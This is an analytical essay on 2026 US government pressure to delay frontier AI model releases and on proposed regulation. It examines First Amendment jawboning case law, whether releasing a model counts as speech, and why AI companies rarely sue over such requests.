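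The power Amodei describes is much broader than the one in Anthropic's draft bill, which requires an imminent danger and a federal judge's order. His proposal would let an agency stop a model before training begins, when the model does not yet exist and can hardly pose an imminent danger. The draft bill's requirement of a judge's order also gives developers a check against being wrongly blocked from the start. Under Amodei's proposal, their protection would depend on the administrative process, including how quickly they could appeal.

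OpenAI had also called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, according to Reuters. Its own framework lets it match a careless competitor, so it has an obvious interest in a law that restrains such competitors.

### The President's refusal and the charge of self-interest

President Trump rejected Amodei's first call for a slowdown in September. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump has argued that strict rules could let China catch up. If he vetoed a bill based on Amodei's proposal, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

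Amodei shares part of this concern. He calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. He proposes slowing China as well by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment and cutting off remote access to data centres. He thinks this would preserve enough of the American lead to allow more caution at home. His argument depends on export controls working well, since an American law would not bind Chinese developers.

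David Sacks, who still advises the President on technology, objects to the companies' motives as well as their proposals. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which means bending regulation to suit the companies it should control. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his August 2026 description of a proposed body to test and approve models as "a DMV for AI", after the American offices known for long queues for driving licences. He said Amodei supported the plan.

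The queue is a serious practical objection, because a centre as small as CAISSI could hold up safe models for lack of staff to test them. Congress could reduce the problem with a larger budget, licensed private testers and a deadline for each decision. But it would then face a difficult choice about whether a developer may launch a model when the testers miss the deadline. Allowing the launch could let out a dangerous model that nobody had finished testing, while forbidding it would make the developer wait because the agency is short of staff.

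The charge of regulatory capture also has some merit. Audits, resident evaluators and secure computing clusters would take a much larger share of a small developer's budget than of Anthropic's. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that rules made for companies that can afford large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut others out. He also complained that Amodei had said nothing about how to control the officials who could stop a model. That point is hard for Amodei to dismiss, given how Anthropic was treated in 2026.

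Other parts of the proposal would not obviously help Anthropic. If every developer had to wait 60 days before using a new model for research, the leader would stay about as far ahead as before. If the rule applied only to models that advance the frontier, the leader's advantage would shrink, because companies catching up might not have to wait. Amodei also opposes letting a federal law override stricter state rules in most areas, and says a company that follows the law should still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. A developer mainly seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

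## When a government request counts as coercion in US law

Amodei wants Congress to give officials a legal power to stop a model and a process for using it. Until then, officials who want a delay mostly have to ask. The main legal limit on asking is the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Officials may try to persuade a company, but they may not threaten it to suppress or punish speech. The Supreme Court developed this rule in disputes over paperbacks, gun insurance and social media posts. No court is known to have applied it to a request to delay an AI model.

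### How the rule developed

*Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), a Supreme Court case, concerned a Rhode Island commission on youth morality that had no power to ban books or prosecute anyone. The commission sent a wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, at least 35 notices naming publications it considered "objectionable" for readers under 18, including the novel *Peyton Place*. In one notice, it wrote that cooperation would "eliminate the necessity of our recommending prosecution". A police officer usually visited soon after a notice arrived to ask what Silverstein had done in response.

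Silverstein stopped selling the books. He could have ignored the notices without breaking any law, but the Court held that his compliance "was not voluntary" and that the scheme was unconstitutional censorship. The ruling still allowed officials to consult a distributor privately if they were genuinely helping him obey a valid law.

In 2015 a federal appeals court applied the rule to Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, who wanted to shut down the adult section of a classified-advertising website. According to Judge Richard Posner's opinion in *Backpage.com, LLC v. Dart* (2015), Dart wrote to Visa and MasterCard telling them to "cease and desist" from letting people use their cards to buy ads on the site. He cited the federal money-laundering law, although his office had no authority to act against either company. Both cut off the site within days.

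Visa swore that it had never felt threatened, but Posner reasoned that a Visa executive could hardly be expected to say anything else in public. One of the company's own employees had written that the sheriff's messages "could easily be taken for blackmail". The court ordered Dart to stop threatening the site's payment companies but left him free to denounce the site.

The Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) concerned a regulator who had power over the companies she approached. The National Rifle Association (NRA) offered its members insurance, some of which broke state law, and Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, was investigating it. The NRA alleged that in February 2018 she told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would be less interested in unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She later sent letters encouraging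 insurers and banks to review their ties with the NRA.

The justices unanimously let the case proceed. At that stage they had to assume that the NRA's allegations were true. The NRA had to allege conduct that, in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action to punish or suppress speech. Vullo's power to pursue the insurance violations did not allow her to use it against the NRA's advocacy.

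Less than a month later, *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) showed how hard it can be to get that far. Two states and five social media users accused the Biden administration of pressing platforms to remove posts, many about COVID-19. Eric Schmitt, who filed the case as Missouri's attorney general, later told a U.S. Senate hearing that it had uncovered a "vast censorship regime". A district judge restricted officials' contacts with the platforms, and an appeals court narrowed his order. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Be Careful What You Ask For* notes that three justices dissented when the Supreme Court suspended the order during the appeal.

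In June 2024 the Court ruled six to three against the order and sent the case back to the lower courts. It did not decide whether officials had coerced anyone, because it held that the plaintiffs had not shown standing to seek the order. Standing, the right to bring a claim, requires an injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and had begun doing so before many of the contacts, so a plaintiff had to connect particular officials' pressure to a platform's later action against that plaintiff's posts. Because the plaintiffs wanted an order covering the future, they also had to show that the harm was likely to happen again.

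Posner found causation easy to establish because the card companies had known about the website's content for years but stopped doing business with it within days of the sheriff's letter.

### Applying the four factors

Several appeals courts use four factors to tell persuasion from coercion: the message's wording and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether it mentioned consequences. No single factor decides a case. Courts admit that the line is not always clear and look at all the circumstances, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in *Vullo* that the factors are only guideposts and that the appeals court erred partly by considering the allegations in isolation.

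**Wording and tone.** The judges in the earlier cases could read the commission's notices, the sheriff's letter and Vullo's guidance, but nobody has published the request over GPT-5.6 or the objection to wider access to Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI described a mild process to Fortune: it shared customers' names and the government gave feedback. But The Information reported that Lutnick told the company not to proceed until more agencies had signed off, which sounds much closer to an order. Reporters learned that officials opposed expanding access to Mythos, but not what they said to Anthropic.

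A politely worded request might still count as coercion. In the NRA case, the appeals court had relied on the "nonthreatening tone" of Vullo's letters, and the Supreme Court faulted it for not considering them together with her private meeting with Lloyd's.

**Power over the recipient** is the factor that most favors OpenAI, because Lutnick had used export controls against Anthropic twelve days before he spoke to Altman. The Supreme Court reasoned in *Vullo* that people feel less free to ignore an official with greater and more direct authority. It contrasted a stern letter from a federal prosecutor with one from an out-of-state school board.

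When officials objected to the Mythos expansion in April, Commerce had not yet sent Anthropic an export-control letter. But the Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation was already in force, so Anthropic knew what other parts of the government could do. The reports do not name the officials who objected, so it is hard to tell what powers they held themselves.

**Whether the company felt threatened.** OpenAI accepted the limit and launched the preview within days. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, a person familiar with the company's thinking said OpenAI was unhappy but expected the approval process to be temporary. Some employees had worried about what the action against Anthropic meant for OpenAI's own launches. Altman's later praise for the process is weak evidence, for the reason Posner gave about Visa. The best evidence would be internal messages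 like the "blackmail" email, but a court can order a company to produce them only if someone sues.

Anthropic's reaction is harder to read. It held back, but it had itself called the model dangerous and was investigating a possible breach.

Scholars disagree about how strong government pressure must be to violate the Constitution. Genevieve Lakier (2026), a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks pressure can be unconstitutional even if the company could reasonably have resisted it. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, replies that the strength of the pressure might still matter. OpenAI would have a stronger case under Lakier's reading, since a company of its size could have resisted a good deal of pressure.

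**Mention of consequences.** No one has reported that officials mentioned a penalty in either case, but a threat need not be explicit, and an offer can be coercive too. In *Vullo* the Supreme Court quoted the federal government's argument that the Constitution does not distinguish between "comply or I'll prosecute" and "comply and I'll look the other way".

The obvious inducement for Anthropic was the guidance that the White House was drafting in April to let federal agencies use Anthropic's models again. If an official had linked that guidance to the 70 proposed customers, the conversation would have resembled Vullo's with Lloyd's, but no report suggests that anyone did. OpenAI could cite the order against Anthropic as an unspoken warning. It could not cite Kessler's remark to Congress about his bureau's "tools", because he made it in July, after the request, but a company that receives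 a request now could cite it.

OpenAI would have had a fair chance of persuading a judge that the request implied a threat, mainly because of Lutnick's involvement and the timing. Anthropic's argument over Mythos would have been weaker. The administration would reply that everything was optional. A White House official told Axios in July that even testing and meetings with government experts were voluntary. Rhode Island similarly argued that its commission only exhorted booksellers and advised them of their rights. The Supreme Court rejected that argument after looking at how the commission's notices worked in practice.

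Derek Bambauer's *The Jawboning Cases End with a Bang Disguised by a Whimper* (2024) proposes a simpler test. A court would consider the threat, the official's authority to justify it and the official's power to carry it out. The test would highlight what was unusual about June 2026, when Commerce had just shown that it could take a model off the market in an evening but had doubtful legal authority to do so.

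### Whether releasing a model is speech

To win, OpenAI would have to show that officials were trying to suppress or punish speech, as well as that they made an implied threat. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately in *Vullo* that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, since enforcing any law involves some coercion. According to Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*, the administration has maintained throughout that it acted purely for national security.

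The case for treating a model's release as speech draws partly on *Bantam Books*, in which the Supreme Court affirmed that freedom of the press covers a book's circulation as well as its publication. A language model produces text, helps people learn and write, and is made of code and data. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects the source code of encryption software, which the government was then restricting under its export rules. The free-speech group FIRE wants courts to apply the First Amendment to AI speech, and warns of government censorship if they do not.

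The main counterargument is that a model is also a tool, and the government may regulate what a tool does. Officials worried that GPT-5.6 could break into computers, a concern unrelated to any opinion it might express. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. It is also unclear whose speech a model's answer would be, since no employee chooses the words.

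In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide. She let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, however. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her decision. No court is known to have ruled on whether releasing a frontier model is protected speech.

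Even if it is, national security might justify a restriction. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment applied. But TikTok had two protections that OpenAI lacked in June: Congress had passed the law openly, and the company got a ruling before the ban took effect.

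I expect the speech argument to work best for a developer that publishes its model weights, because other people can study and build on them, as they could with the encryption code. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6, because customers pay to use a service and never receive the model. The First Amendment may therefore give the most protection to publishing weights, the one form of release that can't be undone.

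Officials have a much weaker legal case when they object to a chatbot's opinions. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* (2025) reports that two First Amendment experts thought *Vullo* gave AI companies solid protection against pressure over answers about the president. Senator Edward Markey argued in a letter to AI companies that an executive order on ideological neutrality in chatbots used federal contracts to influence the chatbots' answers. Unlike those disputes over the content of speech, the June request concerned a model's abilities and its customers.

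If a court treated a release as speech, the customer-by-customer approvals for GPT-5.6 would be hard to defend. The Supreme Court wrote in 1963 that it had tolerated systems for stopping speech in advance only when a judge supervised them and ruled almost immediately on whether the restriction was valid. The Rhode Island commission held no hearing, never explained what "objectionable" meant, and kept books from adults although it aimed to protect children. Officials published no criteria for the GPT-5.6 approvals in June 2026 and offered no appeal. They were concerned about hacking, but the public had to wait for all three versions of the model, including the least capable.

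The lack of criteria could be a problem in itself. The Technology Policy Institute's *Time for Broadcasters to Call the FCC’s Bluff* describes a city ordinance that let the mayor refuse newspapers' applications for almost any reason. The Supreme Court struck down the ordinance because a rejected newspaper could never prove that the mayor had an improper motive, and every newspaper had a reason to please him. An AI company whose preferred customers need the White House's approval has a similar reason to avoid criticising the president.

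A company can avoid the question of whether a model is speech by arguing that officials punished it for its public statements, which is how Anthropic won its First Amendment claim in California. There is little evidence of such a motive behind the release requests. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) suggested that the June export order might be a pretext for punishing Anthropic, which David Sacks denied. Officials can defend themselves by showing that they would have acted the same way without the speech, under a test that the NRA conceded would probably apply to its own retaliation claim. The request to OpenAI supports that defense because officials also restricted a model of similar ability from a company they were not fighting, although they treated that company more gently.

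### Why companies rarely sue

A lawsuit usually takes longer than the delay it challenges. Anthropic got its first injunction against the Pentagon's designation 17 days after filing, which is fast. If OpenAI had sued on 26 June and won an injunction as quickly, it would have come on 13 July, four days after GPT-5.6's general release. A judge might by then have dismissed the case because the delay had already ended.

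Damages are not much of an incentive either. After the unanimous ruling in *Vullo*, the case went back to the Second Circuit court of appeals to consider whether Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. In July 2025 the court ruled in her favour in *NRA v. Vullo* (2025). The judges considered the link between enforcing insurance law against the NRA's partners and harming its speech "markedly attenuated", as quoted in Mealey's *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025). On 23 February 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear the NRA's second appeal, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2026). The NRA had established an important principle, but almost exactly eight years after the meeting at Lloyd's, it could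 not collect damages from Vullo.

An AI company suing the White House would be in a weaker position than the NRA. Vullo was a state official, and the civil-rights statute that allows damages claims against state officials does not cover federal officials acting under federal law. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court held that people cannot claim damages from federal officers for First Amendment retaliation unless a statute allows it. The company could realistically hope only for a court order against future conduct, and *Murthy* requires it to show that such conduct is likely.

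Who sues also depends on how much each party stands to lose. The Supreme Court noted in *Bantam Books* that a wholesaler who loses a few titles has little reason to go to court, so it let the publishers sue instead. Posner made a similar point about Visa and MasterCard. Losing Backpage hardly mattered to them, because it took in $135 million in 2014 while their combined net revenue was more than $22 billion. OpenAI had far more at stake, since the delayed model was its flagship. The short delay and what the government could do next better explain its decision not to sue.

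If OpenAI had sued, it would have been in court against an administration that buys its products and could still send it an export-control letter. OpenAI had also confidentially filed for a stock-market listing on 8 June, according to the Miami Herald, so it would probably have had to explain a major dispute with the government to prospective investors.

Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting in *Bantam Books*, thought that established companies with good lawyers could protect themselves. They could ask a court to declare their rights, or ignore the commission and wait for a prosecution. Ignoring the government is riskier for an AI developer than it was for a bookseller. The bookseller would get a criminal trial before any punishment, but Commerce's June letter took Anthropic's models off the market before any hearing.

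Customers would face their own difficulties in suing. A customer left out of OpenAI's preview would have much better evidence of causation than the *Murthy* plaintiffs had, because OpenAI said publicly that it had limited the launch at the government's request. But the customer would still have to show that it would have got access sooner without the request, and OpenAI had already been considering a staggered launch. The public launch would then have removed the need for an injunction. The organisations that waited for Mythos would have an even harder case, because Anthropic never named them and had its own reasons to go slowly.

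Blake Reid (2026), in *Jawbreaking and Counterboning*, uses a more public dispute to show how weak the legal remedies are. Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, openly threatened television broadcasters over the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, and Kimmel's show temporarily went off the air. Reid concludes that it matters a great deal whether companies refuse unlawful demands. Refusing is hard for an AI developer that has just seen the government take a competitor's model offline.

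### Whether officials should make informal threats at all

Whether a threat is lawful is a separate question from whether it is a good way to regulate. Tim Wu's *Agency Threats* (2011) is the best-known defence of regulating by threat. Most legal scholars treat threats as a symptom of a broken rule-making process, but Wu argues that their merits depend on the state of the industry. When a technology or business model is new, the facts are unclear and keep changing, so informal pressure can be more useful than a formal rule. He finds such pressure much harder to justify in a settled industry.

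Frontier AI in 2026 fits Wu's conditions very well. When officials approached OpenAI in June, the voluntary review framework did not yet exist, and Commerce had only just faced its first public model with strong hacking skills. A detailed rule written that month might have been out of date by autumn.

But Wu's argument weakens as officials learn more, and by August the administration knew enough to write the framework, which it then kept secret.

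Bambauer, in *Against Jawboning*, takes the opposite view of informal pressure. He studies governments' attempts to control online content through threats at or beyond the edge of their authority, and finds them troubling on constitutional and procedural grounds. Jerry Brito (2014), replying to Wu, focuses on threats that an agency has no power to enforce. He also notes that agencies often use informal methods to avoid executive review and other checks on their decisions. Will Duffield, in *Jawboning against Speech*, adds that officials can achieve things legislation cannot by pressuring the right companies.

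These objections apply most clearly where officials lack the power they are hinting at. If Congress had plainly authorised Commerce to suspend a dangerous model, an official who first asked for two weeks' delay would be offering the company a gentler option. But Commerce's authority over remote access to models is uncertain, so a request backed by it may get officials a delay they could not have defended in court. Wu's critics have the better argument here, even if he is right about the need for speed.

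The two sides could still agree on some remedies. *Against Jawboning* lists four: legal limits, damage to the reputations of officials who misuse pressure, more transparency, and openly calling the practice illegitimate. Transparency would still let officials act quickly, as Wu wants, while allowing courts and voters to examine what they did. AEI's *The JAWBONE Act*, which supports a bill against coercive censorship, points out that statutes restricting speech are public and can be challenged promptly, while informal pressure often happens in private calls and emails.

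FIRE proposes a different bill, the SMART Act, which would make federal officials disclose their communications with online services, including chatbots, about moderating content. As FIRE describes it, officials would have to disclose an attempt to change a chatbot's answers. The bill would probably not cover requests that a developer postpone a launch or drop a customer, because those requests don't concern content moderation.
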